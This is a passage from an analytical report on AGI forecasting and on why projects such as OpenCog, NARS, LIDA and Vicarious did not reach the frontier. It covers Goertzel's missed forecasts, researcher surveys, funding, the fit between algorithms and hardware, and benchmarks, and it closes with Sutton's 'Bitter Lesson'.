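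| 2007 | Goertzel | AGI through brain emulation | None | About 2040 | Open |
| 2011 | OpenCog roadmap | Human-level AGI | None in the milestone itself | 2019–2021 | Did not happen |
| About 2011 | Goertzel and Yu | Intelligence of a child of 3 or 4 | $3 million in total | 2015 | Did not happen |
| 2013 | Goertzel | Intelligence of a child of 3 to 5 | About $9 million a year | About 2018 | Did not happen |
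| 2013 | Goertzel | Human-level AGI | $80 million and 80 staff | About 2021 | Did not happen |
| 2020 | Goertzel | Human-level AGI | None | 2025–2040 | Open |
| 2023 | Legg | 80 per cent chance of human-level AI | None | 2036 | Open |
| 2024 | Goertzel | AGI | None | 2027–2032 | Open |

Goertzel deserves some credit for consistency in 2009, when his forecast of seven years still pointed to 2016, the date he had given in 2006. After that, his predicted date moved later nearly as fast as time passed. In 2024 he thought the goal was three to eight years away, only two to seven years closer than the ten years he had forecast 18 years earlier.

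His forecasts were also short compared with other AI predictions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 dated predictions and found that both experts and non-experts most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. They found no group of predictors that stood out as reliable.

The forecasts of Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive A.I., are harder to score. In Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, an undated interview, he mentioned 18 months and three years as possible times until near-human AI had viable market uses, but he did not commit to either. His 30-month plan for a prototype at AGI Innovations had a definite deadline, but he could have met it without getting close to general intelligence.

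Nearly all these dates come from Goertzel and his colleagues, so the score mostly reflects the accuracy of their forecasts. It does not show whether Wang, Franklin or Hawkins had better judgment about timing.

### Scoring a forecast whose condition failed

Armstrong and Sotala count "if A, then B" as a valid prediction, and they treat a plan as a special case, a prediction that the plan will succeed if somebody carries it out. Such a forecast is hard to judge if nobody does. The natural way to treat it is as a cancelled bet, which earns the forecaster neither credit nor blame.

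It is fair not to count a conditional forecast as wrong when its condition isn't met, but this makes such forecasts very safe to issue. For example, a hypothetical founder might give a project a 60 per cent chance of reaching AGI within ten years if it is funded, while a sceptic gives it 1 per cent. If the chance of funding is 10 per cent, then nine times out of ten the project isn't funded and nobody finds out whose judgment was better. The founder looks wrong only if the project is funded and fails, and by the founder's own figures the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 per cent.

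The forecast is also less optimistic than it seems. It gives the project a 10 per cent chance of getting its money and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance of both is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 per cent, though an audience will probably remember the 60 per cent figure.

If the project is funded, the two forecasts get very different scores. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. If the project then fails, the founder, who gave it a 60% chance of success, scores 0.6² = 0.36, and the sceptic, who gave it 1%, scores 0.01² = 0.0001. If the funding never arrives, neither forecast can be scored, so forecasters who want credit for a conditional claim should also say how likely they think the condition is. That probability can be scored whether or not the project is funded.

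Goertzel attached no probabilities to his early dates, so nobody can calculate a score for him. His five-year forecast for Novamente is void because it depended on concerted funding, which he said in 2007 did not exist, and he was still asking for money in 2009 and 2013. The forecast was weak to begin with because it included the condition "and everything went right". If a fully funded Novamente had failed, something would by definition have gone wrong, so the failure could not have disproved the forecast.

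The case for voiding the 2020 forecast is weaker. It was conditional on a concerted effort to fund AGI, and by 2020 DeepMind and OpenAI were among the largest AGI projects in the world. Goertzel could reply that their funding came late and went to methods he didn't believe in. But the forecast was about computer science in general, and he had made a separate one, with an earlier date, for his own project. It seems fairer to count the 2020 forecast as a miss, though not a bad one, since he had only said "quite possibly".

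The 2011 roadmap is the clearest miss because its milestone had a date and no condition. When people questioned it, one of the project's developers in Hong Kong said that the exact number of years was impossible to estimate and depended on funding, among other things, but that with adequate money the work was unlikely to take more than about 20 years. His forecast is more sensible than the roadmap's, but nobody can judge it before about 2031.

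Armstrong and Sotala also recommend looking for the hidden assumptions in a prediction. Goertzel's main assumption was that the project lacked money, which presupposes that the design would work once built. He partly acknowledged this in the 2007 talk, where he called computer science the riskier route and allowed that "maybe the designs we think of will fail". But the dates alone don't show how much his forecasts depended on this assumption.

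### What the money was supposed to buy

Goertzel's cost estimates varied about as much as his dates. In October 2010 he had just finished the last chapter of a two-volume book on how to build human-level AGI by teaching an artificial toddler. In a blog post that month, *what would it take to move rapidly* (2010), he estimated the cost at about $25 million. On another occasion he said $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to find out whether the OpenCog design was adequate, and that with care and luck the project might go ahead at full speed on as little as $1.5 million a year.

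The 2013 proposal asked for $80 million. It also offered to have some of the work done in countries with lower wages, which would cut the cost by a factor of three or more, to roughly the 2010 figure. The price of the childlike system changed much more. Goertzel and Yu had offered one for $3 million. Two or three years later, the price for a child of about the same age was $9 million a year for five years, or $45 million, which was 15 times as much. Even the cheaper version would have cost about four times the earlier price. Estimates for unprecedented software often grow like this, but the increase suggests that the earlier figure had little basis.

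Still, the 2013 proposal contains Goertzel's most testable forecast about timing, because it ties results to stages of spending. In the first stage, the system would reach the general intelligence of a small child and also be useful in language, games, toy robotics, algorithm design, theorem-proving and genetics. The second stage would take three more years, and the system would learn to modify its own algorithms, work independently as a scientist, and attend and pass college classes. Goertzel expected the second stage to be the smaller step, since the first would already have solved the hardest problems. A funder would therefore know to stop if the system had not reached a small child's general intelligence after five years of funding.

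This decisive test was to come only after $45 million had been spent. The practical skills would have been poor evidence in the meantime, because OpenCog's developers had already used parts of the software in all the proposed fields except theorem-proving, and none of that work had needed general intelligence. The comparison with a child was also vague. A three-year-old can follow a story, find a hidden toy and persuade a parent to do something, and a program might do one of these very well and the others not at all.

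A better claim would have predicted a small result for a small sum of money. For example, Goertzel might have said that after the first $1 million, PLN guided by ECAN would solve a set of problems chosen by outsiders with a tenth of the computation that PLN needed with a simple filter. He might also have said that after $3 million, a game character would learn to build steps without any code written for building, and then learn to build a bridge in half the time. Each prediction could have failed within a year or so, and each failure would have been evidence against cognitive synergy, whether or not the rest of the funding arrived.

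OpenCog had some money, including grants from the Hong Kong government for work on game characters and robots. If the plan had specified what the first tenth of the budget should achieve, outsiders could have compared the results with the promise. Without such a target, founders who receive only a tenth of their budget can always say they needed the rest.

### What other AGI researchers expected

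Goertzel also helped survey the views of 21 people who attended the AGI-09 conference in Washington in March 2009. The results appeared in *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011). Eleven of the participants were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the rest were researchers at companies and independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 were doing AI research.

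The questionnaire asked about four milestones: passing for human in conversation (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third-grader of about nine, doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing human intelligence. For each one, respondents gave a best estimate of when it would happen and the years by which they thought its chance would reach 10, 25, 75 and 90 per cent. They then answered again assuming AGI research received $100 billion a year.

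Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give the median year for an even chance of each of the first three, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the one for superhuman AI:

| Milestone | Median year for an even chance |
|---|---|
| Third grade | 2030 |
| Turing test | 2040 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2045 |
| Superhuman intelligence | 2045 |

These estimates have held up much better than Goertzel's own. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives 2020 as his colleagues' median year for a 10 per cent chance of a machine passing the Turing test, and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. Goertzel, by contrast, thought powerful AGI quite possible in 2020.

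So far the median forecasts look too late, if anything. Language models could do written third-grade schoolwork several years before 2030. One of the 21 had suggested that progress in language processing could get a machine through a third-grade exam "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". The Turing test is harder to judge because it comes in different versions. When some respondents asked which one to consider, the researchers told them to think of an hour's conversation, since a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks.

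The answers about money make it harder to excuse Goertzel's dates by pointing to a lack of funding. AI Impacts reports that assuming funding of $100 billion a year moved the estimates by only a few years, though some respondents read the figure as $1 billion because of a typing error. Many of the 21 respondents thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers. Some thought a large increase in funding would slow the field down by turning scholars into administrators. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, point out that the respondents had the most to gain from a bigger budget, so their doubts were probably sincere. Several recommended giving modest sums to a variety of groups rather than funding one crash programme.

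Twenty-one people at one conference is a small sample, and people who go to AGI conferences tend to expect AGI. The survey was also not anonymous, and Goertzel, one of the researchers, was prominent in the field. All this should have pushed the estimates towards early dates, yet they were much later than his. A two-question survey that he and the writer James Barrat ran at AGI-11 got more optimistic answers. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, nearly half of the 60 participants expected AGI before 2030.

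### The forecast about GPT-3

Goertzel also predicted what would not work. In the blog post *GPT3*, published on 31 July 2020, he called OpenAI's new language model "super-cool" but not a path to AGI. He argued that GPT-3 did not understand the language it produced, and he thought this severely limited its practical uses and its value as a step towards something better. According to Mind Matters, he described the big AI companies' approaches as intellectual dead ends that same month.

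Goertzel was right about GPT-3 itself, which was plainly not a general intelligence and made mistakes that a child would not. But his claim was about a path, so it also has to be judged by GPT-3's successors. The strongest systems of December 2026 are GPT-3's descendants by the standard this report applies to OpenCog, because they keep its central mechanism, a very large network that learns by predicting text. Developers have added a great deal, including further training and tools, and Goertzel could argue that the additions matter most. Even so, these systems came out of the line of work he dismissed in 2020 rather than his own.

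People still disagree about whether it also leads to AGI. The leading models' success at long software tasks is hard to reconcile with severe practical limits, but they still do less well at work that needs judgment.

Goertzel has changed his mind about part of this. In the interview with Koetsier, he admitted he had not foreseen that AI could have such a broad economic effect without being AGI. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he still doubted that language models could lead to human-level AGI, because he thought they lacked creativity, but he expected that they could take over about 95 per cent of human jobs. After the release of GPT-5, he told Info-Tech that progress was amazing and looked just as one would expect in the last few years before AGI.

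This leaves little of the original forecast. Müller and Bostrom define high-level machine intelligence as a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. If language models take over 95 per cent of jobs, they will probably meet that definition. Goertzel's prediction will then be wrong by one reasonable standard and right only by a stricter one that requires deep originality. The stricter standard is defensible, since a machine that can do an accountant's work but could never have invented accounting lacks something important. But Goertzel would need to name a piece of creative work that no language model will produce by a certain year, because otherwise he can always call whatever they produce uncreative.

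### Wrong dates and wrong routes

Goertzel seems to have been wrong about OpenCog's approach as well as the date. If the project had only needed more time, it would be further along in 2026 than it was in 2011. Instead, it has rebuilt its software and is still in early development, while much of what he hoped for has come from elsewhere.

He was also partly right about the route. In 2007 he bet that computer science would get to AGI long before anyone understood the brain well enough to copy it, and the frontier systems do draw much more on engineering than on brain maps. But he expected progress to come from a careful combination of algorithms for reasoning, learning and attention, and it came mostly from training one kind of network on more and more data.

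The sceptics of the time made the opposite errors. At AI@50, a 2006 conference for the field's 50th anniversary, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to results Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers, 41 per cent said more than 50 years, another 41 per cent said never, and only 7 per cent said within 25 years. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists another survey of the period, by Bainbridge, with a median of 2085.

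On every date up to 2021 these sceptics were right and Goertzel was wrong. Anyone who had planned a career or a company around his forecasts would have lost out. But his forecast may still prove closer than some of theirs. If AGI arrives before 2063, the midpoint between 2020 and 2106, his date of 2020 will have been closer than a 2006 forecast that AGI was a century away. That seems likely given how fast AI is advancing. The "never" votes look even worse, although nobody can prove them wrong until AGI arrives.

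This is a low standard, however, and his colleagues easily met it. The typical answer at AGI-09 allowed that AGI might take a long time but did not treat it as impossible or very remote, and no other group discussed here has forecast better so far. By 2012 and 2013, the forecasts of AGI researchers and mainstream AI researchers were fairly close. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2040 among 72 people from AGI conferences and 2050 among 29 of the 100 most cited authors in AI.

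Both groups were also vague about how AGI would be reached. At AGI-09 a majority favoured designs that integrate several methods, and no single technique had strong support. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any number of promising approaches. Of all 170 responses, 42 per cent included integrated cognitive architectures, 40 per cent neural networks, 37 per cent faster hardware and 36 per cent large datasets. The answers hardly differed between the groups, except that 46 per cent of the AGI researchers chose whole brain emulation and none of the most cited authors did. So the most cited authors were no better than the AGI researchers at recognising the promise of neural networks, or at foreseeing how much networks, hardware and data would matter in combination.

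## Why none of the designs reached the frontier

Founders and critics have blamed at least seven things: too little money, algorithms that ran badly on the available hardware, weak learning from raw data, components that were never integrated, staff lost to paid work, the lack of a shared test, and a mistaken theory of intelligence. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) applies the "Anna Karenina principle" to computer science: a breakthrough needs many conditions at once, and the lack of any one can stop it. A cause that fits only one project may therefore still explain why that project failed.

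### Mahoney's diagnosis of OpenCog

In early 2019 Linas Vepstas, the OpenCog developer, published a blog post that compared AGI research with astronomy, where anyone can look at the sky through binoculars but important discoveries need equipment like the Hubble telescope. Matt Mahoney, a contributor to an AGI mailing list, responded by diagnosing OpenCog's problems component by component.

By Mahoney's account, DeSTIN and MOSES never ran on hardware powerful enough for anything beyond toy problems. Like most systems of hand-written rules, the language component, RelEx, was brittle, handled ambiguous sentences poorly, and had no effective way to learn from ordinary text. The AtomSpace was supposed to integrate the components, but it scaled poorly across several computers, and the integration never happened. OpenCog had no knowledge base, and investors and developers lost interest. Vepstas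 thanked Mahoney and wrote that they were "on the same wavelength".

That is a striking response from an insider, though Vepstas did not address the individual points. He was still not persuaded by deep learning. A few days later, he wrote that he was "quite certain" one could do better than neural networks, and more easily, and was perplexed that nobody tried what seemed to him the obvious things. Another subscriber, Benjamin, quoted this message in a reply.

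Mahoney's account combines several causes that would have needed different remedies. A faster computer might have made MOSES workable, but it would not have corrected RelEx's errors.

### Too little money

Goertzel has blamed a lack of money for years. In 2010 he believed OpenCog would reach human-level AGI if all its parts worked roughly as expected, but that it lacked proper funding. His $25 million budget in *what would it take to move rapidly* covered 33 people, including about ten AI programmers, five infrastructure programmers, and five people each for robotics and virtual worlds. At $130,000 each, they would cost $4.3 million a year. Computers and an office brought the total to $5 million a year. Hardware would therefore have taken less than 14 per cent of the budget, and Goertzel thought existing computers were good enough.

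Lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because richer projects with similar ambitions also fell short. Vicarious raised ten times Goertzel's budget and ended up in industrial robotics. The Human Brain Project, a European programme to understand the brain by modelling it in a computer, had even more money. It ran for ten years, involved about 500 scientists and received €607 million, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. It did not produce the cell-level simulation of a human brain that its founder, Henry Markram, had said it would achieve within a decade.

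The Human Brain Project's large budget did not prevent disputes about its purpose. In 2014 its leaders cut much of the research on cognition, 18 laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. The board replaced the leadership the next year. The project produced useful neuroscience, including maps of about 200 brain regions and personalised brain models that doctors are testing in epilepsy surgery. The *Independent expert report* from EBRAINS, the organisation that continues the project's work, quotes outside reviewers who praised the project's atlases and simulation tools. The project was not a cognitive architecture, so it cannot test OpenCog's design, but it is good evidence that a bold goal and a large budget are not enough.

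According to the survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues, two of the four largest AGI projects in 2020 modelled the brain (the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain) and two trained neural networks (DeepMind and OpenAI). Only DeepMind and OpenAI went on to build frontier systems.

A famous success on a small budget also came in 2012, when a neural network won the annual ImageNet contest. In this contest, which began in 2010, programs sorted pictures from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes the winning network, which trained for five to six days on two consumer graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the test images, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

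The network's low price is a little misleading, because other people had already paid for most of what it needed. Video games had created the market for graphics cards, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had labelled the photographs. OpenCog had no comparable help. Even so, the 2012 result shows that a university department's resources were enough for a decisive advance, and OpenCog's predecessor, Webmind, once had a research team of 45.

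Lack of money helps to explain why OpenCog stayed unfinished. In 2007 Goertzel estimated that Novamente was about 40 per cent complete, and in 2010 he estimated that "maybe 40%" of the CogPrime design existed in code. These are rough estimates of slightly different things, but they suggest that development was slow.

### Algorithms that did not suit the hardware

Hooker's term "hardware lottery" describes a research idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is neural networks, which lost out for decades. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight affects the error, by the 1960s, reinvented it twice, and combined it with convolutional networks by 1989. But deep networks remained impractical to train because ordinary processors work through complicated instructions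 more or less in order and spend much of their time moving data to and from memory.

Graphics processors (GPUs) do many simple calculations at once, which is what a neural network needs. Two adjoining layers of the 2012 network had 4,096 units each, so one image required nearly 17 million multiplications between those layers alone, and none depended on the result of another. Hooker notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

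OpenCog's central operation is much harder to divide up. A program that follows links through a graph must read each link before it can find the next, and each step may lead to a distant part of memory. NARS has a similar difficulty, because each conclusion changes the priorities that determine its next step. HTM keeps most of its cells inactive, while a GPU works most efficiently when it multiplies full blocks of numbers. So the explanation fits at least three of the designs, and if it is right, they would have done better on machines made for them.

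The history of symbolic AI is some evidence against this explanation. As Hooker points out, symbolic AI once won the hardware lottery. LISP and Prolog, the programming languages that AI researchers used until the mid-1990s, handled logic very well but were clumsy for neural networks. Several special computers of the 1980s, including the Connection Machine and those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, also favoured logic programming. With these advantages, symbolic methods dominated mainstream research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s but did not produce general intelligence. However, the machines had very little computing power by present standards, so this shows only that suitable hardware was not enough at that scale.

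The mismatch has not gone away. *XLOG* (2026) describes a logic engine written specifically for GPUs. On a task that combines reading handwritten digits with adding them up, it was about as accurate as Scallop, an established system, at 95.6 per cent against 94.7. But when it calculated exact probabilities from logical rules, an older program on an ordinary processor answered each query 45 to 100 times faster. The queries were small, and the GPU engine took a fixed time to start each one, so it might do better on larger problems. *REASON* (2026) proposes new hardware for neural, symbolic and probabilistic work together, and evaluates it partly in simulation. OpenCog lists a tool for sending data from the AtomSpace to GPUs among its current research, some 14 years after the ImageNet result.

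Faster chips would hardly help AIXI. Rathi gives the computing time of AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version, as *t*·2^*l*, where *l* is the maximum length of the programs it considers. A computer twice as fast could consider programs one bit longer in the same time, and one a thousand times as fast could consider programs about ten bits longer.

Beren (2023) disputes the idea of a hardware lottery. In his view, brains and deep networks both work, and they look different mainly because their hardware makes different operations efficient. If so, suiting the hardware is a large part of what makes an algorithm good, rather than luck. This seems right for anyone who wants to build something now, since an algorithm is less useful if it needs hardware that doesn't exist. But it doesn't show which ideas would have succeeded on other machines, and Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard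 to assess.

### No way to learn from raw data at scale

Mahoney's complaint about RelEx applies to more than OpenCog. If people have to supply a system's knowledge, its abilities should grow with the number of people working on it. A system that can learn from raw text, images or sound should instead improve with more data and computation, and the supply of both has grown far faster than any AGI project's staff. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" stated this as a general rule for AI research.

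OpenCog, NARS and LIDA fit this explanation well, since all three depended on people or other software to put most of their knowledge into a usable form. HTM, RCN and MC-AIXI-CTW are harder cases because they did learn from raw data, but no one had shown that their learning would keep improving on large, messy inputs.

This narrower explanation fits every design, which makes it somewhat suspect. The frontier systems are the ones that learned from vast amounts of data, so saying that the others could not do this is close to saying that they were not frontier systems. Small experiments are better evidence because their results don't depend on the later spending. Ordinary neural networks read CAPTCHAs more accurately than RCN, learned an artificial grammar faster than HTM, and learned to play games from the pixels on the screen, an input that MC-AIXI-CTW could not handle. HTM did adapt faster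 when the data changed, but the comparisons show that neural networks already had advantages in learning at a scale that a small laboratory could afford.

### Unfinished parts and paid work

Goertzel's theory of synergy makes integration essential, so he had little reason to expect much from a partial OpenCog. He wrote in 2010 that 40 per cent of a brain does not give 40 per cent of its functions. He added that, apart from the core infrastructure, the finished part was not even the right 40 per cent, because Novamente had chosen it largely to meet its paying customers' needs rather than as the best basis for AGI. An early OpenCog blog entry, which Open Hub reproduces, says a couple of months had been quiet because some of the main developers had to spend time on other work, and asks for donations.

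This is strong evidence about OpenCog, and LIDA also had large parts that existed only on paper. But if missing integration was the general cause, designs that did not depend on it should have done better. NARS uses one logic for everything and has worked for years. MC-AIXI-CTW was a complete agent and RCN was a complete vision system, but none of the three reached the frontier. The Human Brain Project shows that money does not guarantee integration. Its scientific director, Katrin Amunts, described its six technical platforms as "rather independent" at first, and Yves Frégnac, one of its members, called its output "fragmented and mosaic-like".

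Paid work also drew staff away at Adaptive A.I., where Peter Voss found that AGI research had essentially stopped. But projects without customers did no better, which counts against paid work as the explanation. Wang and Hutter, for example, worked mostly in universities and had no product to sell. At Vicarious, slow progress towards general intelligence may have led to the move into robotics as much as it resulted from it, since investors usually want something to sell when a distant goal seems to be getting further away.

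In deep learning, paid work also produced resources for further research. A company that wanted better photo search or speech recognition could pay for larger networks, better training software and more data, which researchers could then use for the next problem. When OpenCog's developers used MOSES to analyse genes, the customer got a gene classifier, but the work did little to advance story understanding in the Atomspace. OpenCog now says its commercial projects "don't pay the bills", so they did not finance the main work very well either.

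### No shared test

Entrants in the ImageNet contest all had the same images, categories and deadline, so everyone could see when a method stopped improving and fell behind. The AGI projects had no equivalent contest for complete cognitive systems, so when a founder described a new robot demonstration as progress, nobody could measure how much progress it showed. Madl had proposed a "Cognitive Decathlon" for LIDA-like agents, but the field did not adopt a common contest.

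Goertzel wanted what he called an "AGI Sputnik", one demonstration so impressive that the world would take the subject seriously. Such a demonstration comes at the end of the work, but a contest is useful much earlier because it can show that a program is better than last year's, even if it is still unimpressive.

The cases with a public test support the idea that tests expose weaknesses quickly. RCN kept its lead on CAPTCHAs for only about a year, and general agents soon moved beyond the small problems of 2011. But exposing the weaknesses did not fix the designs. OpenCog's developers could have learned sooner from a benchmark that they were stuck, though not what to do about it.

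Standard benchmarks might have misled these projects. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that a method can look superior because of the tests a research community chooses. An image contest would not measure NARS's ability to revise a belief or LIDA's ability to reproduce the timing of human attention. This is a fair defence of a young project, but it gets weaker with each decade that the project's supporters do not establish a test on which it wins.

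### A mistaken theory of intelligence

Voss thinks that success depends on having the right theory, and that his own is sound. In the 2019 discussion that Benjamin quotes, he reported steady progress over 17 years on about $10 million and 150 person-years of work. He thought $100 million could go a long way towards a working "proto AGI". He wrote that DeepMind had not made good use of the $200 million or $300 million it had spent, because it lacked "a proper theory of intelligence", and he guessed that Vicarious had the same problem. He also dismissed Mahoney's estimates of the computing power that AGI would need, arguing that people can build a flying machine without reverse-engineering a bird.

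Voss's claim implies that a group with the right theory should do more with less, and that DeepMind should have stalled, which it did not. In *The Secret is Out*, a more recent statement of his position, Voss still describes his theory as solid and is looking for a strategic partner. Vicarious fits his claim only if we accept his guess about its theory, since the company had detailed ideas about how the brain sees.

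Critics can apply the same explanation to the founders. The founders' theories conflict, so most of the theories must be at least partly wrong. But a project's failure is poor evidence against its theory when the project never implemented most of it. NARS could also satisfy Wang's definition of intelligence perfectly without being very capable.

Krizhevsky and his colleagues built their 2012 network without a theory of general intelligence. They explained their choices mostly by practical results. One kind of unit trained several times faster than another, and removing any convolutional layer made the network less accurate. Although they built in some strong assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels tend to be related, they did not need an agreed theory of mind to make the advance that mattered most. This counts against the founders' shared belief that somebody had to find the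 right structure for a mind before building one.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Money | Learning from raw data | Outside test | At the frontier in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCog | Small and irregular | In some components | None for the whole design | No |
| NARS | Mainly a university project | Very limited; input must be in statements | Small comparisons | No |
| LIDA | Navy money for its predecessor | Mostly unfinished | Human data, not rival systems | No |
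| MC-AIXI-CTW | Universities and public bodies | Yes, in small games | Small standard problems | No |
| Numenta's HTM | Private company | Yes, in simple streams | Benchmark of its own | No |
| Vicarious's RCN | $250 million | Yes, for letters and simple images | CAPTCHAs; a neural network soon did better | No |
| Human Brain Project | €607 million | Not its main aim | None for general intelligence | No |
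| 2012 ImageNet network | Two consumer graphics cards | Yes, from 1.2 million labelled images | Annual contest, which it won | Its training method is |
| DeepMind | Google's backing from 2014 | Yes, including from pixels | Atari, Go and many others | Yes |

DeepMind is the most useful comparison because it began close to the other projects. Legg came from Hutter's group and shared the other projects' goal of building a general agent. Unlike those projects, DeepMind adopted deep learning as its main tool and tested it on problems that outsiders could score. Google's money came afterwards, but DeepMind already had private investors, so nobody can fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of the money.

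Vicarious shows that $250 million is not sufficient, and the 2012 network was an important advance made without a large budget. These cases don't show how far $25 million would have taken OpenCog, and money plainly still matters a great deal at the frontier.

The cases also don't show which causes mattered most. Seven causes, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and the table has only nine rows. Several causes tend to occur together, since a project short of money takes on paid work, which leaves its parts unfinished, and an unfinished system is hard to test. The projects in the last two rows were included because they succeeded. Many other groups that used deep learning never came near the frontier, so the table is a poor guide to a new deep-learning company's chance of success.

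### How gains brought money and hardware

The causes make more sense as parts of a loop than as separate obstacles. The loop starts with a gain that outsiders can measure. When Krizhevsky and his colleagues spread their network over a second graphics card, they could double the number of feature detectors in most of its convolutional layers, and the error rate fell by 1.2 percentage points. A funder could see roughly how much the extra card had helped. The researchers also wrote that their results should improve if they simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

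A successful method then attracts more people. *The Benchmark Lottery* describes how a recognised method gets more follow-up research, more tuning and better settings, all of which improve its results further. Success also attracts investment in hardware. Dean (2022), who led much of Google's AI work, recounts how the early successes of deep learning led engineers to design chips that suited it even better than GPUs did. By Hooker's figures, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million, takes two or three years to develop, and pays for itself only if it is used for more than three years. Companies will take that risk for a method with proven customers. The new chips make larger networks affordable, and the larger networks get better results, which attract more research and investment.

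If each round of growth doubles the computation that a method can use, ten rounds multiply it by about 1,000. Marcus (2025), a critic of scaling, estimated that around half a trillion dollars had been invested in it by early 2025. That is about 20,000 times what Goertzel had asked for in 2010.

OpenCog could not get started on this loop. According to its theory, the big gains would come when the parts worked together, so a modest investment could not be expected to produce a modest, measurable improvement. Goertzel had talked to a number of people who could afford to fund the whole project and who, he thought, would have done so if they were confident it would succeed. But a cautious investor would ask an AI expert at the local university, who would probably reply that human-level AI was centuries away. Goertzel called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because he needed money to build the great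 demonstration that would attract funding.

Numenta and Vicarious had measurable results and got further. But neural networks soon matched or beat them on the same kinds of task, so later investors had little reason to choose the alternative. NARS and LIDA hardly competed for investors' money.

The loop also does some harm. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for Transformers may lock the field into that design and leave better ideas without efficient hardware. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the accelerators everyone was using. A promising idea can therefore lose because it arrived late, and a new design in 2026 has to compete with both the established method and many years of tuning.

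### Nobody has tried these designs at frontier scale

The founders' strongest reply is therefore that nobody has given OpenCog, NARS or LIDA anything like the resources that went into language models. Even Vicarious had about one two-thousandth of Marcus's figure of half a trillion dollars. The reasoning used to dismiss these designs would also have led an observer in 1995 to write off neural networks. Brooks, a roboticist, notes that neural networks took 60 years of research and that people declared them dead many times along the way. Goertzel made this argument in his answer to Mahoney. He conceded that OpenCog had attracted less money and moved more slowly than he had hoped, but maintained that the architecture was sound and that neural networks had once disappointed their inventors in the same way.

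The reply is correct, and nothing in the table disproves it, but it is a weaker reason to expect success. Neural networks had already learned to solve small problems, and by 2012 their error rate on a standard set of handwritten digits was below 0.3 per cent, close to human performance. They lacked enough data and fast enough hardware, and the same basic method improved when these arrived. OpenCog's small tests were much less encouraging, since ECAN clearly helped PLN only on a problem that the developers had altered to suit it.

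It is also unclear what frontier scale would mean for most of these designs. Developers can scale up a neural network by buying more chips and data. For OpenCog in 2010, however, Goertzel mostly wanted programmers, and the project still had to solve several research problems, each big enough for a doctoral thesis. More computation would let NARS take more steps, but its designers would still have to find a control mechanism that chooses good ones. Monty is in a better position because its developers have measured how its computation grows and can at least say which obstacle to remove first.

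The closest thing to a well-funded trial is Astera's billion-dollar programme under Dileep George. Goertzel writes in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that the programme's mission statement reads almost like a paraphrase of arguments from OpenCog's circle. But George's team is also hiring experts in large-scale machine learning, so if the programme succeeds, someone will have to run the same system without its brain-inspired parts to find out whether they made the difference.

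## What the evidence says about explicit design and learned representations

The most direct way to test whether part of a system matters is an ablation, which means running the system without that part. Nobody could do this for a complete OpenCog or LIDA because neither was finished. But DeepMind did it for a Go program, and ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs an abstract reasoning contest, did it for a small brain-inspired network. Those experiments, along with Cyc, a 40-year effort to write down common sense by hand, are better evidence about explicit design than the failure of any one AGI project.

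### Six levels of design

People design every AI system at some level. A language model learns its facts from text, but engineers chose its network, its training data and the error that training reduces. So it makes more sense to ask which decisions people should make by hand:

| Level | What it settles | In OpenCog | In a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and rules | What the system knows | People, parsers and databases supply them | Training extracts them from text |
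| Format | How the system stores knowledge | Atoms with truth and attention values | Numbers that training adjusts |
| Learning algorithm | How experience changes the system | MOSES, PLN and others | Small steps that reduce an error |
| Network structure | Which parts exist and how they connect | Different algorithms around one graph | A stack of similar layers |
| Control loop | What the system does next | The attention economy picks atoms | One piece of text at a time, plus any scaffold |
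| Objective and data | What counts as success, and what the system learns from | Developers' goals, virtual worlds | Predicting human text, then earning rewards |

The projects of the 2000s differed in what they specified by hand. OpenCog, NARS and LIDA needed people to supply much of their knowledge. Numenta and Vicarious left most facts to learning and relied instead on the structure of their networks and, in Numenta's case, a new learning algorithm. The failures of OpenCog and Vicarious therefore count against different kinds of design.

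### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI systems, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He thought 70 years of AI research had repeated the same pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method overtakes the system by using far more computation. Sutton argued that researchers make this mistake because they plan as if their computing power will stay the same. If the price of computing power halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much by the end of a ten-year project.

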